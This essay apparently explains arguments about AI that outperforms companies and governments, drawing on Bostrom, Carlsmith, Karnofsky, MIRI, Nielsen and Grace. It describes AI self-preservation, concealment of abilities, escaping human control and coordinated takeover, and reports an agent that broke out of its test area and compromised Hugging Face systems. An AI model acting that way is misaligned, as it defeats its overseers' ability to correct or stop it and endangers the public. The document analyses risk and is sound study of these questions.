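# AI That Outperforms Human Institutions: Why It Would Matter for Risk, How to Measure It, and What the Evidence Shows

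## What does it mean for an AI to outperform an institution?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or proving a theorem. Researchers have mostly judged it against individual people, such as chess champions, radiologists and law graduates. One line of argument about catastrophic risk instead compares AI with institutions. An institution, or organisation, is a lasting group of people, such as a company, government agency, charity or research field, who coordinate their work towards goals. An AI outperforms an institution when it advances the institution's goals further in the real world than the institution does.

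People who study risk care about this comparison because organisations are the most powerful actors. How dangerous a more capable AI would be depends on its competence (what it can bring about), its motive (what it is trying to bring about) and its power (what its position lets it do). These can vary separately. For example, a surgeon who has lost her licence is still competent to operate but no longer has the power to, and we can't infer from either fact what she would want to do in the operating theatre.

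### The basic terms

The AI systems most people know are chatbots, which answer a message and wait for the next one. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as using software or sending messages. For someone travelling to Lyon, a chatbot might list the trains, while an agent could buy the ticket, notice on the morning of the trip that the train was cancelled, book a later one and write to the hotel. The argument about risk mostly concerns agents, because a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

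Developers usually measure how good a system is by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score means little unless it is compared with human performance, called the human baseline. A translation app may do better than a tourist with a phrasebook, worse than a professional interpreter, and much worse than the translation service of the European Commission, which works in 24 languages. "Better than humans" may refer to any of these baselines.

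Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as one person across most cognitive tasks. It would be like a good remote colleague who can draft a contract, find a mistake in the accounts and learn a new booking system in the same week. Some definitions differ, though. *The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, which argues at length that AI could cause human extinction, defines AGI as an AI that can do every task a person can do on a computer. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a much higher bar for "full" AGI, requiring top expert performance at essentially everything, which no single human achieves.

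Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI far beyond human ability across nearly all tasks. A pocket calculator does not qualify because it far exceeds human ability only at arithmetic. An ASI would have a similar lead in law, chemistry, negotiation and nearly every other field. Some definitions also require it to outperform large groups of experts, which makes institutions a relevant comparison.

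An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a shop's customer-service program that is told to reduce the number of complaints might hide the complaints form, which lowers the number without making customers any happier. A more serious case of unintended behaviour came to light in July 2026, when an agent belonging to the AI company OpenAI left its test area and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the agent was out for a week before OpenAI realised, and by then the FBI already knew. The developers did not intend the break-in, but it is harder to say whether the agent had an unintended *goal*, because an agent can also break into a computer as a means to a goal that its developers did set.

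### Knowing about fundraising and raising money

An AI might answer a charity's questions about fundraising, such as when to send the Christmas appeal, how to word a letter to someone who gave once and never again, and what share of first-time donors usually come back. Somebody already knows the answers and the questions don't change, so a marker can score all the AI's responses in an afternoon.

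An AI might, for example, try to raise more money in a year than an established charity does. There is no set of correct answers to grade it against, so its score is the money it brings in. It might have to work from an out-of-date donor list, compete with a rival that launches its appeal in the same week, respond to a newspaper story about executive pay, and arrange for its largest donor to meet someone in person. A letter that worked in March might stop working in June because other charities have copied it.

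Raising the money takes real-world competence, which is the ability to bring about intended results outside a test, where information is incomplete and other actors respond. The knowledge that a quiz measures is part of this, and probably a large part, but a system can have all of it and still lose track of a twelve-month plan or fail to notice that an appeal was badly received. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, calls this problem the "evaluation gap" and warns that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Benchmarks may overestimate a system that would do poorly with real donors, or underestimate one that would do well with better tools and a few more attempts.

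Results in the world can mislead too, because they depend on position as well as ability. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, shows that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, as a popular definition has it, then Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would be among the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin the most intelligent who ever lived. They are (or were) clever men, but they stand out because they command (or commanded) a state.

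A famous charity raises money partly because it has a name, a registration number, a bank account and decades of bequests. These are affordances, meaning the permissions, access, money and legal standing that let an actor use its abilities. A mediocre AI that takes over the charity's name and mailing list will raise more than an excellent AI without a bank account, which will raise nothing. A comparison of competence has to give both sides the same affordances, or at least record what each side had.

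### Why the comparison is with organisations

Very little that changes the world on a large scale is the work of one person. An airliner has too many parts for any one person to design. A vaccine needs laboratory scientists, thousands of trial volunteers, factories, and a regulator the public trusts. Armies depend on supply depots and tax offices to fight wars, and presidential candidates need pollsters, lawyers, donors and canvassers to win. Organisations can do these things because their members divide the work and catch each other's mistakes. They also outlast their members, so a company can spend fifteen years developing an engine even if few of its engineers stay that long.

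An AI could be better at engineering than every individual engineer and still be less capable than Airbus. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, distinguishes an AI more capable than any human from one more capable than humanity as a whole, and thinks people could quite possibly build the first kind without everyone dying. The economist Glen Weyl, in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), considers corporations and democracies to be superintelligences already.

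Software blurs the line between one worker and many because it can be copied. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, treats large collectives of cooperating AIs as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. By the report's conservative estimate, the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But a million copies of an AI as capable as a good engineer would not automatically match a company like Airbus, because they would still have to divide the work and catch each other's mistakes, which is most of what an organisation is for.

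Institutions also vary greatly in size, so "better than an institution" can refer to very different levels of capability. Genewein and colleagues describe ASI as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Fortune (2025), covering an open letter that called for a ban on superintelligence, described it as technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. These two standards are far apart, and both are far above outperforming a mid-sized charity. An AI that could outperform only the charity would put some fundraisers out of work but would not threaten a state.

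### The argument in three sentences

Organisations run the world because they can discover, persuade and build more than any individual can. An AI that did these things better than organisations could get its way even when they opposed it. If such an AI were misaligned and nobody could stop it, people would lose control of their future.

The argument for risk is that an AI more competent than human institutions would gain power from that competence, and that it would have goals its users don't share. Both claims need defending, because an AI might outperform a ministry at every task without having access to the systems it would need to act, or it might have wide access and want only what its users want.

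Connor Leahy made a similar argument to a committee of the Canadian Senate in April 2026. Leahy co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture and is now the US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. According to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he told the senators that if a non-human force outcompetes people in scientific and military development, persuasion, politics and business, that force will, other things being equal, decide the future. He added that such systems do not yet exist.

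Science, persuasion and technology are the usual examples because they are the main ways thinking turns into influence over the world. People use science to find out what is possible and technology to turn that knowledge into things that work. As Leahy put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, humans go to the moon and chimpanzees don't, and humans control the planet.

Persuasion also matters because people control money, votes and access to laboratories, so an AI that cannot act physically needs their help. When a senator asked how an AI could gain political control in a democracy, Leahy said to imagine every citizen with a personal KGB agent who uses fake media, promises, bribes and blackmail to influence them. Intelligence services cannot do this today because agents are expensive to train, but an AI as good as a top agent could run as a million copies.

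Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has used people from nearly the same fields as his comparison. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker quoted his description of "powerful AI" as much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. This is a lower bar than outperforming an institution, because it compares AI with individuals. Leahy's lists usually add business and war, which draw on science, technology and persuasion but also require a lot of planning and management.

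### Leahy's formulation

The shorthand "better at reality than institutions" has no known author. The closest traceable wording is Leahy's, which exists in more than one version.

In December 2025 Leahy told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that superintelligence is AI "more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks", according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025). "All humans" could mean each human singly or all of them together. Leahy's next sentence, about systems that out-compete "any human" in science, business, persuasion, politics and warfare, suggests that he meant each one singly. Gabriel Alfour, also a co-founder of Conjecture, then extended the comparison to organisations, saying that such systems would outsmart corporations, national security establishments and governments as well.

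In Everlast AI's German-language interview *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, Leahy explicitly compared superintelligence with humans as a collective. According to the English transcript, he described it as "more competent than all of humanity combined" and as much more competent than all companies and all governments.

Leahy's definition before the House committee also required that the AI be capable of acting beyond human oversight and control, and in the interview the AI is completely autonomous, with no oversight at all. Both versions therefore settle by definition whether people could keep control of an extremely competent AI, which should remain an open question. Only the part of the definition about competence is useful for comparing AI with institutions.

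In the Modern CTO podcast episode *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, the host pressed Leahy for the line between today's models and superintelligence. Leahy answered that nobody knows where it is, and compared the situation to driving through thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead. He takes this as a reason to stop the car. Without a known threshold, his phrase as it stands does not specify anything to measure.

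Others describe superintelligence in much the same way. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. He said on Clearer Thinking in May 2026 that he knew of no standard definition, and defined it himself as an AI better at every cognitive task than any human, and "likely every human combined". In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book on extinction risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares assume that no individual or real-world group could compete with a superintelligence in any domain of practical importance.

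Leahy, Bourgon, Yudkowsky and Soares all want to prevent superintelligence, so they have some reason to describe it in stark terms. But Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also compare it with organisations, and they add that even an ASI would not be omnipotent.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the leading developers have stronger models than any they have released. Genewein and colleagues list several examples of what AI has done. It rewrote Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, in a different programming language in under two weeks. It found and confirmed nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. It also proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow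 up (grow without limit) in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. These results go well beyond benchmark scores, and the software jobs would ordinarily take a team. A computer can check most of this work, for example by testing the rewritten program or verifying the proof. Fundraising differs in a way that matters greatly for the comparison with institutions, because its success depends on people who may change their minds when a rival makes a better offer.

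## Why would outperforming institutions make an AI dangerous?

The argument that such an AI could get its way against everyone else has four premises:

1. Power today comes largely from abilities such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. What stops a dangerous person or company is other organisations that also have these abilities.
3. Nobody could reliably stop a system that was better at them than all existing organisations.
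4. The goals of that system, or of the people who controlled it, would therefore decide what happened.

Premise 4 holds for good goals as well as bad ones, so the case for catastrophe needs a further argument about motive. The writers who make that case also focus on different premises and don't all have the same catastrophe in mind.

### Which abilities bring power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a well-known list of decisive abilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in support of something like premise 1. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, an AI that wanted to take over the world would benefit most from six:

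- intelligence amplification, to make itself smarter
- strategising, to reach distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal computers and money
- technology research, to build weapons and surveillance systems
- economic productivity, to earn the money for everything else

Bostrom calls these superpowers, and an AI has one only if it is substantially better at the task than the rest of civilisation combined. By this standard, even the US National Security Agency lacks the hacking superpower. Premise 3 then follows almost by definition, because if a system can out-hack and out-plan everyone else combined, nobody is left who could stop it. An AI might not need all six superpowers at the start, since one that was very good at AI research could develop its own social skills.

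Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) also supports premise 1 but sets a lower bar. Its condition, "advanced capability", requires a system to outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Much like Bostrom's, its examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. But the condition compares AI with individuals, who are easier to outperform than organisations.

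Carlsmith acknowledges that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, and that a full version of the argument may need AI to automate more than his condition requires. He answers that AI systems can form groups and use technology too. Human abilities limit what a company of people can do, and human values restrain it, in ways that wouldn't apply to a company without people.

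Bostrom and Carlsmith both assume that greater intelligence tends to bring greater power, but the evidence from other animals is mixed. In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. A supercomputer might be more intelligent than us without controlling us, just as an elephant is more intelligent than a mouse but doesn't control it. Carlsmith concedes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, and that a lone, uneducated human would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

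These examples count against the idea that brainpower alone brings control, but less against the idea that an AI would be dangerous if it outperformed institutions. If people became powerful by storing knowledge, passing it on and dividing up the work, then the AI to worry about is one that does these things better than a company or a research field.

### How the checks could fail

Premise 2 is that most protection against dangerous actors comes from institutions that are roughly as capable as the actors they check, such as police forces, courts, rival firms and foreign armies. For example, if a drug company hides deaths in a trial, a regulator can catch it without being cleverer than the company, but it needs toxicologists who can read the data and notice that forty patients are missing. Premise 3 is that these institutions would not be capable enough to check an AI that outperformed them.

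Institutions also react mostly to what they can see. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) warns that a superintelligent adversary would hide its full abilities and intentions, and would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. Yudkowsky and Soares also defend premise 3 in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), and they expect any such conflict to be hopelessly one-sided. They describe the AI they fear as "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in an online *Book Review*). Like Bostrom's superpowers, this definition assumes much of the conclusion. The national-security site Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, what will happen before the first superhuman AI arrives, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

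One objection to premise 3 is that the checkers would have AI too. If many companies and governments own advanced systems, perhaps none of them would get far enough ahead to bring down civilisation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, responds to this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with one another, all that matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

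Karnofsky deliberately sets motive aside and asks readers to suppose that, for some weird reason, people keep building AIs that team up against them. Without this assumption, a bank under attack from one AI could defend itself with another, and premise 3 would be much weaker.

Granting the assumption, Karnofsky mainly argues that the AIs wouldn't need to be geniuses. Systems about as capable as people could win by outnumbering humans, because running a copy of a model costs far less than training it. He admits that people could try to unplug the servers, but thinks a large population of AIs could probably get around this, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent computers for them.

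### Counting the copies

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 operations (basic calculations) and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It would also be enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and around 6% of the world's working-age population.

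The answer is much smaller with today's figures. Leading developers rarely publish how much computing their models use, so this estimate relies on a rule of thumb. Language models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text about three-quarters of a word long. Training takes roughly 6 operations per token for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and running the model takes roughly 2. Whatever the model's size, the computing used to train it could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

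The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3, its 2025 open model, on about 36 trillion tokens. The computing used for training would be enough to generate about 108 trillion tokens of output. A copy of the model that writes 50 tokens a second nonstop produces about 1.6 billion in a year, so the same computing could run roughly 70,000 copies for a year. Each would write about fifteen times faster than a person talks.

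Our estimate is therefore a workforce the size of a large company's, while Karnofsky's was a sizeable fraction of humanity. His is more than 4,000 times larger because his hypothetical model needs far more computing to train, relative to what it needs to run. Our estimate is also rough. Many developers now also train models by trial and error, which takes computing that the rule leaves out and would raise the estimate, but computers tend to run models less efficiently than they train them, which would lower it.

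The count would also grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, which makes 11.25, and round down. If spending stopped growing, falling costs alone would still multiply the count by at least four each year. Starting from 70,000 copies, and assuming that developers spend all the growth on more copies of the same model, the numbers would be:

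| Years from now | Copies, at tenfold a year | Copies, at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| 2 | 7 million | 1.1 million |
| 4 | 700 million | 18 million |
| 6 | 70 billion | 290 million |

At the faster rate, the count passes Karnofsky's 300 million in less than four years, and at the slower rate it takes about six. But developers will spend much of the extra computing on larger models and on research. The copies would also be of a current model, which can't yet do everything a remote worker can. The calculation therefore supports only part of premise 3: if an AI good enough to replace office workers arrives, a shortage of computers probably won't keep its numbers small for long.

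### Competence supplies no motive

Yudkowsky and Soares separate ability from goals. In their example, a driver who ends up at a supermarket has steered well if she wanted groceries and badly if she was trying to reach a hospital. A more intelligent mind is better at achieving its goals, but we can't infer its goals from its intelligence. An AI that outperformed the World Health Organization at controlling malaria might have no aim except to control malaria.

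MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that a system able to finish a large engineering project has to keep going when its plans break down. MIRI's researchers think this persistence would also lead it to treat people as obstacles if they interfered with its work or tried to change its goal or switch it off. The system wouldn't need a survival instinct, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Money and influence also help with almost any goal.

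An AI that outperforms institutions is dangerous mainly if its goal is wrong, and MIRI expects it to be wrong. Developers train a model to behave in certain ways, but they can't reliably give it a particular goal or check that it has that goal. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food, a preference that worked well until foods like doughnuts became available.

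MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't step in aggressively. Carlsmith shares much of their reasoning about power. Nuclear waste is hard to clean up, he writes, but it isn't *trying* to spread, whereas an AI with the wrong goals might be. He reaches a far lower number because he treats each step as uncertain. His argument has six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070:

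| Step | Carlsmith's 2021 probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that has advanced capability, makes plans, and understands how power over people would help with them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Making such systems safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
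| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Competence appears only in the first row. If we grant the first two rows, and so assume highly capable AI and strong incentives to deploy it, the 2021 numbers in the other four multiply to only about a 10% chance of catastrophe. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether such systems would seek power and whether people could correct them in time.

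### Three routes to catastrophe

MIRI, Karnofsky and Carlsmith worry that a misaligned AI could take control. The AI would be pursuing goals of its own that it acquired by accident in training, and it would have to be competent enough to beat whoever tried to stop it.

A small group could also use a perfectly obedient AI system to take control. The motive would then be human, so this risk doesn't depend on a theory of machine goals. Institutions are checked by their own staff as well as by each other. According to *Liberty by Design*, a work on how AI could lead to tyranny, companies, governments and armies all fail if enough people walk out, and most soldiers would refuse a direct order to fire on civilians. A general planning a coup has to worry about whether his troops will obey, but he would not have that worry with a fully automated army.

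An AI needs less competence to help a leader seize power than to defeat every other organisation. It has to do the staff's jobs well enough that the leader can manage without them. Better alignment may even increase this risk, since a plotter would want an AI that reliably follows its owner's orders.

Even if nobody takes control, AI could be dangerous by making terrible weapons easy to get. This would take only a system with research and engineering skills and someone who wants to use them to make weapons. The system wouldn't need goals of its own or exceptional ability in strategy or persuasion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that the future doesn't depend on alignment alone, because AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring very rapid technological development, and many other challenges with it.

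### The vulnerable world

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks people who worry about AI have concentrated too much on the first of these dangers, the rogue machine. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the power ASI would confer matters most, whether people or machines use it. He accepts that abilities such as research bring power (premise 1), but the catastrophe he describes doesn't depend on whose goals prevail.

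His case builds on Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one only by luck, and we can't uninvent a technology once we have it.

Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a nuclear bomb needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and explaining would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. In reality,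 a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, so that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

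Such motives can be dangerous even if very few people have them. If one working-age adult in ten million wanted to blow up a city, there would be about 500 such people worldwide. Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities in which ordinary motives are enough. One example is a weapon that lets whichever state strikes first escape retaliation, in which case an institution does the damage.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls such inventions "recipes for ruin". He asks whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build a device that destroys the world. Whether such a recipe exists depends on physics and on facts about the world, such as which viruses our immune systems can fight, and not on AI. Most people find the idea absurd, just as the atomic bomb once sounded absurd. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry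 at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the bomb would never go off.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. Then their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and a strong spark. Burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire they start spreads across the sand and consumes everything. Nobody would have suspected the danger until they understood enough chemistry to cause it.

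There may be an easy way to destroy the world even though nature hasn't stumbled on one. Nielsen argues that nature searches at random, while someone who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous arrangement.

He thinks ASI would find such recipes much sooner and put them within reach of people who lack the skill to find them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. They made nerve gas and tried to spread biological weapons. They killed dozens of people, far fewer than they hoped, but an AI could supply the competence they lacked.

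Developers train their models to refuse requests for this sort of help. Nielsen doubts that this will keep working, because armies and some open-source groups will want models that don't refuse, and because the refusals are easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Alignment research may even hasten the danger. The training method that made ChatGPT polite also helped make it a commercial success, which set off a race to build more powerful systems.

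In the earlier of his 2023 essays, Nielsen lists four hopes, any of which would be enough to avert this kind of disaster. Perhaps no recipe for ruin exists, or ASI can't find one, or the ASI's safeguards keep people from getting it, or nobody who gets it will be both willing and able to use it. He strongly doubts all four, but gives some reasons to take the second seriously. However clever physicists were, they needed a huge particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson, and nobody could have learned how the human body works without experiments. A very capable AI might greatly speed up science and still be unable to make the worst discoveries.

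Nielsen thinks the best objection to his own argument is that institutions will cope as they have before. They can restrict the machines that make DNA, screen orders for viral sequences and send in the police, and they will have AI to help. This approach has dealt with the early problems of thousands of inventions. Scientists have also recently acted before any harm occurred. One group had been working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones and which might escape every immune system. The group published a warning and gave up the work.

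Nielsen replies that institutions need time to adapt, and that a weapon can be simple to make and very hard to defend against. In a postscript to the 2025 essay, he gives a stronger version of the objection, which is that anyone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times more destructive power would have predicted ruin, without foreseeing the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. He still thinks it is foolish to assume that governance will improve fast enough this time.

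His argument changes which comparison with institutions matters. An AI would be dangerous if it helped people invent new diseases faster than a public health agency could learn to contain them, even if the agency were still better than the AI at nearly everything else it does.

How worried we should be then depends largely on whether the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom considers this an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't. Nielsen calls the view that it doesn't the "Friendly World Hypothesis", and believes that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes down to whether people accept it. Evidence may not settle the question, because the most direct way to prove that a recipe for ruin exists is to describe it in detail, which would also give it to anyone who wanted to use it.

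## Are companies and governments already a kind of superintelligence?

Companies already do things no individual could, pursue goals that differ from the public's, and seek money and influence. If this combination would make an AI catastrophic, we might expect companies to have caused a catastrophe by now.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, turned this thought into an objection. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, took the standard argument for AI risk and rewrote it about corporations:

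1. Corporations are likely to pursue goals, because pursuing goals is profitable.
2. Those goals are likely to be very bad for people. A company that cares only about revenue may be useful for a while and then use its influence to harm society, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals they want it to have.
3. Corporations are far more capable than individuals, so they will either destroy humanity quickly or gain power bit by bit until they control the future.

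Hardly anyone believes this conclusion, although Grace thinks the argument describes some real problems with companies. She suggests that companies might be held back because they consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, because they aren't smart enough, or because they aren't coherent enough. If any of these is the reason, the argument about AI is incomplete until somebody shows that AI systems are different in that respect. AI Impacts still lists the objection among those that need an explanation.

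Companies may be too mild an example, though. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any firm. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them, and some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions of people. Companies might have kept nuclear weapons too if governments had let them. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever.

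The record of organisations is therefore less reassuring than the record of companies alone. It is also relevant to questions of power, since a government controls a software company through courts, police and an army rather than by being better at software.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, notes from a reading group on his book, summarises:

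- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and is best at work that splits into parts.
- A quality superintelligence does thinking that people can't do in practice, much as people do thinking that other animals can't.

Companies come closest to the collective form of superintelligence. AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom requires performance that vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many general domains. No existing company could meet that standard, because existing companies are themselves current cognitive systems.

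Companies do worse on speed. A firm can't write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. An organisation may even be slower than its members. If someone steals chewing gum from the American retailer Target, an employee can react at once, but only because the company worked out its procedures months or years earlier. If the company as a whole had to decide on a new response, the thief would leave long before it did so.

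Adding more people doesn't reliably produce better work either. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did. Nobody can run that experiment, but there are some smaller ones.

### Aircraft, Go and chess

Some years before Grace wrote, Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with companies in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the website Arbital. He argued that organisations are superhuman only at work they can divide among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the landing gear.

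Go is different. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play it in 2010, before computers had mastered the game. The company could let its best player choose the moves, but it probably couldn't play much better than she could alone, so it would lose to the world champion. He also cites the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat the rest of the world over the internet. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies often seem worse at strategy than their own chief executives.

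Crowds have done a little better at chess since then. In 2025, more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). Carlsen said they had played "very, very sound chess", though perhaps without choosing the most enterprising moves (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). A year earlier, around 70,000 people had lost to the former champion Viswanathan Anand (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*).

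The draw is impressive because very few of those 143,000 people could have managed it alone. But it still fits Yudkowsky's claim. The crowd played about as well as the best individual, and an ordinary chess program would beat both.

Laboratory experiments show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects several, most of them decades old, in which groups usually beat individuals. In a 1938 study, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study, groups beat individuals at a game like twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. These experiments tested small groups on puzzles, so they are weak evidence about large organizations such as Boeing.

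### The best of many ideas

Even when a team can't divide a task, it can ask everyone for an idea and use the best one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a simple model of this, which he describes in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of the ideas score between 80 and 120. Each member of a team has one idea, and the team always picks the best. The average score of the chosen idea is then:

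| People in the team | Average score of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 1 million | 197 |
| 7 billion | 228 |

Miles ran a simulation and quotes lower scores than these calculated ones (about 135 for a thousand people), but in both cases each tenfold increase in the team helps less than the one before. A team of a thousand is still very good, since one person working alone would need more than 1,500 attempts, on average, to have an idea worth 165.

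Now suppose an AI's ideas averaged 200, with the same spread. Its average idea would be slightly better than the best idea from a million people, and the best of a hundred of its ideas would average 250, which is better than the best from all of humanity. The scale is arbitrary, so the example doesn't measure how good any real AI is, but it shows why better minds might achieve things that adding more people can't.

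As Miles says, the model overestimates companies. People who went to the same universities tend to have the same ideas, so the thousandth employee adds less than the table implies. (This problem would probably be worse for copies of one AI, because they all had the same training.) The team also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, with the help of a move that a commentator at first took for a mistake. Managers at a company playing Go would almost certainly have rejected that move if a junior employee had suggested it.

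### What a company can't do

Yudkowsky lists several ways an AI could differ from a company. He uses the example of a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

An AI could think faster than a company. A company can do many jobs at once, but when each step depends on the one before, the work goes no faster than people can do the steps. Miles compares a company to a hard disk sent through the post, which delivers a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. He thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control companies.

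An AI could also copy itself whenever it got more computers, whereas a company has to recruit and train new people. Yudkowsky expects the copies to cooperate perfectly, unlike employees, who have their own careers and consciences and can hire lawyers. The AI could instead use the extra computers to run one bigger mind, whose parts would exchange information far faster than people can by talking.

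Finally, an AI might be able to rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, and then use the improved ones to find further improvements. A company can reorganise its departments, but it can't redesign the brains of its executives.

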